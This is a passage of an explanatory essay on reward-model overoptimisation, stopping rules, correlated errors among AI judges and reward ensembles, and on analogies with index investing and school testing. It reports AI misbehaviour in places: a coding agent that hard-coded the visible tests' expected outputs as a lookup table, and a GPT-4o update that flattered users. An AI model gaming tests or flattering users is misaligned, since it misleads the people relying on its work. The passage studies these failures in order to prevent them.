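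If errors have light tails and are independent of quality, the theory predicts that weakening the penalty keeps improving the answers. But the gold scores in the 2022 experiment fell. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because errors depend on quality. They give an example in which the reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly but makes large errors on middling ones. Nearly all the highest-scoring answers are then middling ones whose scores are too high, so selecting more strictly by score never raises quality above middling.

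Capping the reward removes heavy tails but can distort the goal. A trading agent with capped rewards would be penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one. A cap also does not correct errors that depend on quality, so the developer still needs an independent check.

### Why accuracy does not locate the peak

Developers often judge a reward model by how well it predicts preferences on a fixed set of comparisons, but a model that predicts better may still be worse to train against. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied reward models that write out a verdict on two stories, using a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes as the gold standard. Reward models that reasoned before deciding were more accurate at every size than those that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the chatbot trained with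 the immediate verdicts reached a higher peak score.

In the comparison with 4-billion-parameter models, the gold rating of the chatbot trained with the reasoning model rose to 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, the final version would win only about 15% of comparisons against the peak version. A less accurate off-the-shelf reasoning model, which had not been trained on these preferences, produced a chatbot rated 542 at the same step. The more accurate reward model was therefore the better choice if training stopped near the peak, but not if it ran for all 460 steps.

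The researchers also trained the two kinds of reward model differently, so reasoning may not have caused the difference in results. All these ratings depend on the gold model, which agreed with 79% of held-out votes on human-written stories but may judge a trained chatbot's stories less well. A small follow-up with another AI judge was inconclusive.

### When automated tests supply the reward

For programming, developers often replace the reward model with automated tests. A test result is more objective than a prediction of what someone will prefer, but the tests cover only part of what the user wants.

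*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on 30 tasks, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each task has a written specification and two sets of tests. The agent can run the visible tests, which check individual features, as often as it likes. The hidden tests check those features in combination, as a user would use them. For a database, the visible tests check joining two tables and, separately, grouping rows, while a hidden test might require both in one query. The difference is the percentage of visible tests the program passes minus the percentage of hidden tests it passes.

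Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever AI model they used, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely. The gap between visible and hidden scores was larger on longer tasks. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks with a reference solution under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks with one over 25,000 lines. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, although the fit was loose (R² = 0.21).

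One agent, asked to write a C compiler, wrote a genuine one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it produced a 2,900-line lookup table of the visible tests' expected outputs, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure discarded the compiler because the lookup table scored higher on the visible tests. This is overoptimisation in the strict sense, because the hidden score fell as the visible score rose.

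Most gaps are harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues call the gap a measure of reward hacking, but they found that deliberate tricks were rare. More often, features worked alone but failed in combination. Combining features is harder than implementing them separately, so an agent that never saw the visible tests might also do worse on the hidden ones. When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the C compiler grew by 25 points.

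Longer searches did not reliably close the gap. The trend was clearer in an earlier study by the same team, on speeding up code for graphics processors. The visible measure improved without the hidden one improving in 26.4% of tasks after 10 steps and in 57.8% after 100. The hidden measure was the speed of training a whole model, so some of these cases may be genuine improvements to code that takes up too little of the total time to matter.

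Human supervision reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under continuous human guidance passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. It handled valid programs well but accepted many invalid ones, such as a program that defines the same variable twice. The large test collection used during its development contained only valid programs.

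Removing cheating examples before training may also help. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a setting in which researchers can compare the test-based reward with the true one. It reports that after the researchers removed every cheating example from the initial training data, cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning and the true reward reached about 0.78. This method requires somebody to identify the cheating examples first.

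### Automatic stopping rules

Several methods try to stop optimisation automatically. *EvalStop* (2026) describes a rule that uses scores on a separate evaluation to decide when to stop training. In simulation, 98% of the runs it stopped were overoptimising, and it wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. Two simpler rules, stopping at a fixed point in training or when the loss levels off, either stopped far too many healthy runs or caught only about half as many overoptimising ones. Nobody has reported results for EvalStop on real training runs.

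*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a detector of suspicious answers to decide when to stop optimising, which gave better results than a KL penalty. GPT-4 judged the results, so they reflect any biases it has.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an algorithm, HedgeTune, that uses a sample of answers with both proxy scores and true rewards to calculate the best n for best-of-n. Picking the highest-scoring of n answers makes an answer n × u^(n−1) times as likely, where u is the fraction of answers with lower proxy scores. Weighting the sampled answers by this factor gives an estimate of the average true reward for any n. When n is large, nearly all the weight falls on the few highest-scoring answers, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how accurately those were judged.

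*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes drawing from the starting model's answers that score above a threshold, as a safer alternative to taking the top answer. If the threshold keeps the top 1%, the KL divergence from the starting model is log 100, or 4.6, however many answers the model generates. More sampling therefore can't cause overoptimisation, but someone still has to choose the threshold.

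### Choosing a stopping point with fresh checks

All these methods need some measure of true quality, at least to set them up. A developer can get one as follows:

1. Set aside two groups of requests that played no part in training the reward model or the chatbot. Use one group to choose the stopping point and the other to confirm it.
2. Save versions of the chatbot at regular intervals. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, d grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so equal intervals cover the curve evenly. For best-of-n, multiply n by a constant factor each time.
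3. Ask people to compare each version's answers with the starting model's, without telling them which is which. For code, run hidden tests that combine features and include inputs the program should reject.
4. Find the version with the best result, then choose the earliest version whose result is not clearly worse.
5. Test the chosen version once on the second group of requests and report that result.

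The overall curve appears only in the average over many requests, so results from a single request can be misleading. Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and scored −0.34, while the best of 30,000 was about a pothole and scored 0.55.

Suppose people compare best-of-n answers with single answers on 1,000 requests, with these invented results:

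| Answers sampled | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against a single answer | 60% | 65% | 64% | 66% | 63% | 61% |

Each result has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so 16 samples are not clearly worse than 256. They also take a sixteenth of the compute, so the developer should choose 16. The developer can't locate the exact peak from these data, but this hardly matters because the curve is flat. The second group of requests is necessary because the highest of several noisy results is probably too high, as is the best of many benchmark scores.

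For code, the developer should choose by the score on the hidden tests, not by the gap between hidden and visible scores, because a program that passes no tests has a gap of zero. If an automatic search is given the hidden results after every step, those tests become another target, so the final check needs tests the search has never used.

The chosen point applies only to that reward model, starting model and training method. After reaching it, the developer can collect new comparisons of the current chatbot's answers, train a new reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a distance d into k equal stages, each with a new reward model, would add b × d × log k to the gold score. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, two stages would raise the score at d = 2.7 from 1.4 to 2.3. They did not test this prediction. It assumes that a and b stay the same at every stage, so the developer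 would need new human comparisons after each one.

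## Checking whether reward models and AI judges share the same errors

Developers who don't trust a single reward model can average the scores of several. To compare finished systems, they can have a panel of AI judges (language models that grade other models' answers) vote on which answer is better. Either method helps only if the models combined make different mistakes. If they all overrate long answers, the combined result will too. Reward models built from the same data can also push many companies' chatbots towards the same faults.

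### How concentrated the reuse is

There is no public count of which reward models developers train against. The largest companies rarely release theirs, and download figures for open ones don't show what people use them for.

Open reward models have a lot in common. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) describes two models trained on the same 80,000 comparisons, one built on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the other on Google's Gemma-2-27B-it. RewardBench, the most widely used benchmark for reward models, checks whether a model gives the better of two answers a higher score. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), an updated version of the Llama-based model led RewardBench when that version was released and had the most downloads of the five reward models in the study. The highest scorer of the five came from another developer, but its training data shares a lineage with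 Skywork's.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor to RewardBench and listed its 21 leading entries, seven of which came from Skywork. Judging by their names, nine of the 21 start from a version of Llama, four from Gemma 2 and three from Alibaba's Qwen. The formula for counting use gives an effective number of about 3.8 base families. This overstates the variety, because four of the Skywork entries belong to a newer series that, according to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), uses the same 26 million comparisons for every base model.

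*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) argues that a reward model inherits biases from its base model, so the choice of base model matters. The ten open reward models in that study all start from Llama 3 or Gemma 2 models, but the researchers chose the ten themselves. These lists also don't show how often each model is used. If most developers trained against the same one of the 21, the effective number would be close to 1.

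### Measuring agreement beyond chance

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so their overall agreement is poor evidence of shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option, average | Expected if models guessed at random |
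|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

On the Hugging Face questions, models from the same developer agreed about 7 points more often, and models with the same architecture about 8 points more often. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed over 13 points more often than two models of average accuracy, while models from the same developer agreed only 2 points more often.

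Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used all the questions and corrected for accuracy instead. Their measure, CAPA, is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option, given the probabilities each assigns to the options. Expected agreement is what that probability would be if the models were just as accurate but answered independently and spread their wrong answers evenly. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. By chance, both would be right on 64% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on another 1.3%, so expected agreement is 65.3%. If observed agreement is 80%, it exceeds the expected level by 14.7 points out of a possible 34.7, and CAPA is 14.7/34.7, or 0.42. A value of 0 would mean the models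 agree no more than their accuracy implies.

Goel and colleagues grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group that came from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend.

Both measures probably overstate shared error, because they treat all wrong options as equally likely, when some are more plausible than others. Faulty answer keys inflate them further, since good models will give the same correct answer and the measures will record a shared mistake. This could explain part of the rise in measured shared error with accuracy, because questions with faulty keys make up more of a strong model's recorded errors.

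### Judges that favour similar models

Shared errors can distort rankings when one model grades another. Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. They used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure each model's actual accuracy and its similarity to each judge.

Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. More accurate models also tended to be more similar to the judges, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after adjusting for accuracy. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as right and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice versions, 51% to 41%. Leaving the judge's own answers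 out of a ranking therefore doesn't remove the bias.

Kim and colleagues showed how this can happen by using one model as the judge and marking the other models' answers against its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge gets 80 of 100 questions right, and that when it and another model both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
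|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 90 |
| Right answers that match the judge's | 57 | 78 |
| Wrong answers that match the judge's | 10 | 5 |
| Answers the judge marks as right | 67 | 83 |

The judge raises the weaker model's score and lowers the stronger one's, so a 30-point gap shrinks to 16. Kim and colleagues found this pattern on both leaderboards, and scores were often inflated further for models from the judge's own company. A real judge may score more accurately, because it can recognise a correct answer it would not have produced itself.

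### How many votes a panel is worth

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on four tasks. Three tasks involved reasoning about short texts. Each item in these tasks had been labeled by 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. The fourth task was RewardBench. Kohli recorded which of 1,000 items each judge got wrong, correlated these records and applied the effective-number formula for shared error.

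| Task | Effective number of judges | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

On MNLI, a majority vote of judges with the same individual accuracies but independent errors would have been about 94% accurate. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, it would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

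Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the judges' "errors" may be reasonable readings. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was still only 2.67. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation. Weighting the judges by accuracy closed little of the gap to independent voting.

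Using one judge per company didn't help either. The seven judges chosen this way were worth only 1.93 independent votes, and the two most similar judges overall, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check labels for online products, found that model family mattered more. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families, though the higher figure may reflect that some configurations differed only in their prompt. Together, the 21 configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes.

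The *SynthAVE* panel nevertheless beat each of its members, which most of Kohli's panels did not do. So a panel with correlated errors can still be the best choice, especially when no member is clearly better than the rest. Finding the best single judge also requires items with known answers, which a developer may not have.

The larger risk is treating the votes as separate pieces of evidence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones. The study repeatedly drew 100 pairs of answers and tested whether the judges preferred the better answers. The result was statistically significant in 79% of the samples when every vote was counted as independent, but in 52% when each pair was counted once. The extra findings were correct because the preferred answers were in fact better, but the same method would produce too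 many false positives when two systems are equally good. Evaluators should therefore calculate the standard error from the number of questions, not the number of votes.

### Three ways to combine reward models

A group of models whose scores are combined is called an ensemble. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three rules for combining reward models:

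- The mean rule averages the scores.
- The worst-case rule takes the lowest score.
- The variance-penalised rule takes the mean and subtracts a multiple of the variance between the scores.

Suppose five reward models score two answers as follows, and the multiple is 0.5.

| | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Answer B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 7 | 2.2 | 1 | −0.7 |

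The mean favours B because of one extreme score, which may be an error. The other two rules favour A.

Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and ensembles of five small reward models. The five models in each ensemble learned from the same comparisons and differed only in their random starting values and the order of training examples. In one version, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

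In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the mean rule still led to overoptimisation, but the worst-case and variance-penalised rules did not. In reinforcement learning, those two rules reduced overoptimisation and needed only a small KL penalty to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which removed much of the improvement. Ensembles of four or five members gave most of the benefit.

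These results are encouraging, but the set-up favours ensembles because labels reversed at random don't give the reward models a shared bias. Human annotators may all favour confident or well-formatted answers, and reward models trained on their labels could all pick up that preference.

### Why different pretraining helps more

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing factually accurate news summaries. The first two used human preferences. At each of three model sizes, they pretrained a language model five times with different random seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices), then fine-tuned each version into a reward model five times per task, again with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models per task at each size.

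The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons. But two reward models from different pretraining runs chose a different answer from the same 16 candidates more than half the time. The researchers could then compare ensembles of five from separate pretraining runs with ensembles of five from the same run. On Reddit summaries with the largest reward models, best-of-n gave these win rates against the starting model, as judged by a still larger reward model:

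| Reward signal | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining seeds | 90% |

Preference data doesn't fully determine how a reward model should score answers unlike those in the data. Reward models from the same pretraining run start with the same internal features, so they tend to score such answers similarly. A new pretraining seed changes both the model's initial parameters and the sample of text it learns from, which gives it different features. The experiment supports this explanation. Other reward models from the same pretraining run also overrated the answers that one reward model scored highest, while those from different runs scored these answers much lower.

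Pretraining five models is expensive. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews cheaper designs, such as giving one model several output layers or training several small add-ons to it. The resulting reward models share most of the same underlying model, so they probably also share more errors than separately pretrained ones.

### Errors that every member shares

Reward models still shared some errors even when they were pretrained differently. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, about half of the assistant's answers contained lists after reinforcement learning against an ensemble of reward models, compared with about 8% of the answers people had preferred in the training data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more from the original post. When the model was trained to write factually accurate summaries, they became shorter and left out numbers, which made mistakes less likely but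 also made the summaries less informative. All the reward models in the ensemble rewarded these changes, so averaging their scores didn't prevent them.

Using evaluators from different model families may not be enough to avoid shared errors either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on school arithmetic, using the average verdict of four evaluators from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families as the reward. Accuracy improved at first and then fell while the reward kept rising. The Qwen evaluator was the model being trained, so the evaluators were not fully independent of the model they graded.

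*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why averaging can work. If the combined reward is close to the true one on the starting model's answers, improvements in the first carry over to the second. Averaging brings the two closer when the members' errors cancel. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate what happens when some errors don't. Suppose each of J judges has an error made up of a shared part with variance C and an individual part with variance U. Then

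variance of the average error = C + U/J

expected disagreement between judges = U × (J − 1)/J.

As with benchmarks that share errors, adding more judges reduces only the individual part of the error. Disagreement between judges doesn't depend on C, so they would look just as consistent if C rose from 1 to 10. The variance-penalised rule has the same problem, because it subtracts nothing for an error that all members make.

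Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can reveal the errors the judges share. High scores are equally consistent with a good answer and a mediocre one that every judge overrates. Telling the two apart requires outside information, such as human checks or tests with known answers.

That outside measure also has errors, which become part of every judge's apparent error and make the judges look more alike than they are. Afrin and Shihab solve this by using two outside measures with independent errors. To compare two judges, they subtract the first measure from judge 1's scores and the second from judge 2's, then calculate the covariance of the remainders. Because the outside errors are independent, they don't affect the covariance on average. This works best if the two measures come from different methods, such as an exact test and a group of human reviewers.

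### What a reward model's benchmark score predicts

Developers often choose reward models by their RewardBench scores. But *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, those with higher scores tended to produce worse chatbots when used in training.

The 2025 successor uses mostly new requests from real users and four candidate answers instead of two. Malik and colleagues tested how well it predicts best-of-n results by having 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each question from seven benchmarks. The models' average scores on the successor and in this test correlated at 0.87, but the models varied widely in quality, so the correlation is little help in choosing between two leading ones. *RM-Bench* (2024), another reward-model benchmark, also found that higher scores went with better best-of-n results in programming and mathematics.

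The results of reinforcement learning were much harder to predict from benchmark scores. Malik and colleagues trained a chatbot against 17 reward models. Among those from the same model lineage as the chatbot, benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to about equally good chatbots. Some of the highest-scoring reward models came from a different lineage and often failed to improve the chatbot. It also did worse when the reward model had learned from different kinds of requests than those used in training the chatbot.

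This makes it harder to build a diverse ensemble. Members from other families are more likely to make different errors, but they may be worse training signals for this chatbot. Malik and colleagues recommend copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself. But if many developers do this with the same comparisons, their reward models will still share any errors that come from the data. Mixing data sources is a partial remedy. Combining Skywork's comparisons with another open set gave every base model in the study a higher average benchmark score than either set alone.

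Developers may also have fitted their reward models to the original RewardBench. Scores on the old and new benchmarks correlated less for outside models than for those Malik and colleagues had trained. But outside models also differ more in design, which could weaken the correlation even without any fitting.

The fall in scores is even weaker evidence. One leading 70-billion-parameter model scored 95.0 on the old benchmark and 76.5 on the new one. If its mistakes were independent, a model that ranks the right answer above any one wrong answer 95% of the time would rank it above all three wrong answers 86% of the time. The change in format alone could explain about half of the drop, and harder questions could explain the rest.

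### When an extra signal made a chatbot worse

An additional reward signal can do harm even if it contains new information. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

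User ratings were a reasonable source of evidence and differed from the existing one. But people sometimes like answers that agree with them, and giving weight to the ratings reduced the influence of the signal that discouraged flattery. OpenAI's standard evaluations and user trials had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company's release checks didn't include a specific test for flattery. The update combined several changes, and OpenAI didn't publish results for each, so the ratings' share of the harm is unknown.

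### Choosing complementary reward signals

A developer can use the following procedure to decide whether another reward model, judge or source of feedback is worth adding.

1. Collect answers from the current chatbot and from versions that have had more optimisation, since shared errors may appear only in unusual answers. Have people assess them without seeing any reward scores, and add a second, independent measure where possible.
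2. Put all the candidate signals on the same scale and calculate each one's errors against the outside measures. Then calculate the correlation between the errors of each pair, using the two-measure method if possible.
3. Choose the signal that most reduces the error of the combination, which may not be the most accurate one. Suppose the existing signal has an error variance of 1. A candidate with the same variance and an error correlation of 0.8 would reduce the variance of the average to 0.90. A less accurate candidate, with a variance of 1.5 but a correlation of only 0.1, would reduce it to 0.69.
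4. Train briefly with the existing signal alone and with the combination, and compare the chatbots by fresh human checks. This catches signals that look good on a fixed set of answers but train the chatbot badly.
5. During training, track simple features such as length, lists, copying and agreement with the user. If one moves far beyond its level in the answers people preferred, have people check whether the change is an improvement, even if all the signals approve of it.
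6. Record the existing signal's score separately before and after adding the new one. If it falls, find out which behaviour it had been preventing before changing the weights.
7. Keep at least one good measure out of training altogether, for the final check.

Coste and colleagues left open whether ensembles help as much when developers regularly retrain their reward models on new human comparisons. A developer who can afford only an ensemble or regular retraining can test both in step 4. Retraining has the advantage that new comparisons can correct an error all the ensemble's current members share, unless the people making the comparisons share it too.

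## How far the comparison with index investing and school testing holds

Concerns like those about overused AI benchmarks arose earlier in index investing and school testing. Index funds may push up the prices of the shares they buy, and schools under pressure may raise test scores without teaching much more. Researchers have measured both effects. Their results help show when heavy reliance on a measure distorts it, though they aren't evidence about any AI system.

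### How index funds could raise prices

A stock index is a list of companies, each weighted, usually in proportion to its market value. An index fund buys shares in those proportions without judging whether any company is worth its price. *Passive Investing and the Rise of Mega-Firms* (Jiang, Vayanos and Zheng, 2025) reports that such funds grew from 0.44% of the US stock market in 1993 to 16% in 2021.

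When a company joins an index, the funds that track it have to buy its shares, and other investors have to sell. If those investors sell readily once the shares look slightly expensive, the price hardly moves. Otherwise, it rises until enough of them agree to sell. Economists describe this willingness with an elasticity, the percentage by which investors cut their holdings when the price rises by 1%. Then

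price rise = percentage of the company's shares that the funds buy / elasticity.

If the funds buy 7% of the shares, the price rises by 7% when other investors' demand has an elasticity of 1, and by 0.7% when the elasticity is 10. The effect therefore depends as much on the other investors as on the funds.

### Joining the S&P 500

The S&P 500 is an index of about 500 large American companies. In 1986, Shleifer reported that since September 1976 stocks had risen abnormally, by about 3%, when S&P announced that they would join the index. The gain lasted at least ten days and was larger when index funds bought more. Harris and Gurel reported a similar rise the same year, also of about 3%, but found that prices fell back within two weeks, as van Binsbergen, David and Opp (2026) note in *How (Not) to Identify Demand Elasticities in Dynamic Asset Markets*. That reversal makes the rise look more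 like a temporary premium for selling at short notice than a lasting change in price.

Joining an index may also be good news about a company, which would raise its share price even if index funds bought no shares. *Demand Curves for Stocks Do Slope Down* (Kaul, Mehrotra and Morck, 2000) avoids this problem by studying a 1996 change to the Toronto Stock Exchange's index formula, which increased the weights of 31 stocks but revealed nothing about the companies. The stocks' prices rose by 2.3% more than expected in the week of the change and did not fall back over the next seven weeks.

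The effect grew with the funds at first, but later shrank. If the other investors had stayed equally reluctant to sell, it would have kept growing. *The Disappearing Index Effect* (Greenwood and Sammon, 2025) found that the average gain for companies joining the S&P 500 fell from 7.4% in the 1990s to less than 1% in 2010–2020. According to *S&P uncovers ‘index effect’ disappearing act*, a study by S&P's own index company found that the median gain fell from 8.32% in 1995–1999 to −0.04% in 2011–2021.

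In the 2022 draft of their paper, Greenwood and Sammon estimated that index funds now buy 7–8% of the shares of a company joining the S&P 500. With a price rise of 0.8%, the draft's average for the 2010s, the formula gives an elasticity of about 9. This is probably too high, because the funds' purchases overstate the new demand. More than 80% of recent additions moved up from S&P's index of medium-sized companies, so funds tracking that index sold while the S&P 500 funds bought.

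The draft also found that trading had become cheaper and additions somewhat easier to predict, though neither fully explained the decline. Institutions' total ownership of a company barely changed when it joined the index, which suggests that professional investors were selling to the index funds. Banks had also built specialised teams for this trade. Greenwood and Sammon argue that the mispricing grew until it was worth exploiting, and that investors then removed most of it by trading on it.

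One large exception was Tesla, which joined in 2020 as the biggest addition ever relative to the index's size. Vijh and Wang estimate that it gained 66.7% more than the market between the announcement and the day it joined. A single company's share price can rise for many reasons, so this doesn't show how much index funds contributed.

### The whole market and its largest companies

Effects may be larger when investors have no close substitute. Someone who finds one stock expensive can buy another, but someone who finds the whole stock market expensive has to move into bonds or cash. *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2021) estimates that investing $1 in the stock market raises its total value by about $5, while standard models predict a rise of only 5 to 10 cents. The paper attributes the larger effect to institutions that have little freedom to respond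 to prices, such as funds that must keep a fixed share of their money in stocks.

Hahn, He and colleagues (2026), in *Granular Instrumental Variables*, repeated the estimate with a method suited to the small number of investor groups in the data. Using all twelve groups, they got $5.05 for 1993–2018, but a statistical test rejected the assumptions behind this figure, perhaps because the groups respond differently to prices. Using only the six largest groups, which hold more than 97% of the stocks, they got $8.70, and the test did not reject the assumptions.

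Van Binsbergen and colleagues argue that the usual methods cannot measure how sensitive investors are to prices (their elasticity), because people buy shares partly to resell them. Suppose the central bank credibly promises to keep a stock's price 1% higher for a year. A buyer pays 1% more and can resell for 1% more, so investors have no reason to sell until the support is about to end, however sensitive they are. A researcher who saw no selling after the announcement would wrongly conclude that investors ignore prices. In their model, if investors can trade daily and a price change lasts two years on average, the estimated elasticity is 1/730 of the true one. They still find that permanent purchases could plausibly raise the market's value by about $2 or more for each dollar spent, even without constraints on institutions.

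The $5 estimate doesn't apply directly to the growth of index funds, because a saver who moves from an ordinary fund to an index fund brings no new money into stocks. In the simplest version of Jiang and colleagues' model, the switch doesn't change prices, since both funds hold the same portfolio.

Index investing can raise the price of a large company that is popular with investors who buy for reasons unrelated to its worth. Professional investors may bet against the company by selling borrowed shares. As savers switch to index funds, the funds buy more of the company and the professionals have to enlarge their bet. For a company this big, the bet adds noticeably to their risk, so they demand a higher price before they will sell. At a higher price, each swing in the stock costs them more, which makes them even more reluctant to sell. Overpricing is therefore hardest to correct in the largest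 companies.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on S&P 500 funds from 1996 to 2020. In quarters when flows into the funds were one standard deviation higher, the ten largest companies beat the index by an extra 0.69 points, the 50 largest by 0.53 and the 200 largest by 0.15. Over 99 quarters of average flows, the effect on the top 50 adds up to about 29% if none of the quarterly gains reversed, though Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that some may have. The model, with realistic settings, produced only 0–4%.

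### Matching the parts

In the comparison with AI, each stock stands for a benchmark, and its price stands for the scores that models get on it.

| Index investing | AI benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A stock's price | Scores on the benchmark |
| What the company is worth | Ability on fresh tasks |
| The stock's weight in the index | The benchmark's prominence |
| Money flowing into index funds | Effort that developers put into raising scores |
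| Arbitrage, in which investors sell overpriced shares | Independent retesting |

The comparison is useful mainly because of the last row. Index funds grew while the effect of joining the S&P 500 on a stock's price shrank, because other investors had learned to sell to the funds. Likewise, heavy use of a benchmark doesn't by itself show that its scores are inflated. It also matters who retests the models, how soon, and whether anyone acts on the results.

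Professional investors may know that the share price of one of the largest companies is too high and still not try to correct it, because doing so is risky. Similarly, an evaluator who suspects that a score is inflated may do nothing, because writing new tasks is expensive and mostly benefits other people.

### Where the comparison fails

Training a model towards a benchmark can make it better at the task, whereas buying a company's shares changes the company at most by making it cheaper to raise money. Nearly all the progress on the old image benchmarks carried over to fresh replicas of them. A score that rises because models are trained towards the benchmark may therefore still be accurate. But if a share price matched the company's worth to begin with, a rise caused only by index funds buying the stock moves it away from that worth.

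Investors also have a financial incentive to correct errors that people who test AI models lack. An investor who spots an overpriced stock can profit by selling it, and the sale lowers the price. Even with this incentive, the market for index additions took two decades or more to adjust. Retesting a model brings no such profit, so a benchmark depends on organisations that have other reasons to check it, and the old score stays on the leaderboard until somebody removes it.

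Benchmarks are easier to correct than stock prices for two reasons. First, evaluators can measure ability on fresh tasks, at least approximately, whereas nobody can directly observe what a company is worth, so economists still argue about whether a price is wrong. Second, a benchmark's popularity makes retesting more worthwhile without making it riskier. Researchers wrote new versions of GSM8K and audited SWE-bench Verified because so many developers used them. The argument that the largest stocks are the hardest to correct therefore doesn't apply to the most popular benchmarks.

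### A school district that changed its test

School testing is a closer precedent, because teaching changes what pupils can do, as training changes a model. *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) studied a large American school district that pressured its schools to raise scores. The district replaced one commercial test with another in 1987. Three years later, the researchers gave the old test to a sample of pupils.

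The table shows average third-grade mathematics scores in grade equivalents. A score of 4.3 is what a typical American pupil would get in the third month of fourth grade.

| Year | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 4.3 (official test) | – |
| 1987 | – | 3.7 (official test) |
| 1990 | 3.7 (researchers' sample) | 4.3 (official test) |

The simplest explanation for the 1987 and 1990 results is that teachers had prepared pupils for whichever test was in use, and that much of the gain didn't carry over to a different test of the same subject. On its own, the drop of about half a school year in 1987 could have meant only that the new test was harder. That is unlikely, because by 1990 pupils did well on the new test and badly on the old one. A single fresh replica of a benchmark leaves the same uncertainty, since lower scores could mean only that the replica is harder.

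Low motivation can't explain the whole pattern. Pupils may have tried less hard in 1990 on a test that didn't count, but scores first fell in 1987, when the new test did count.

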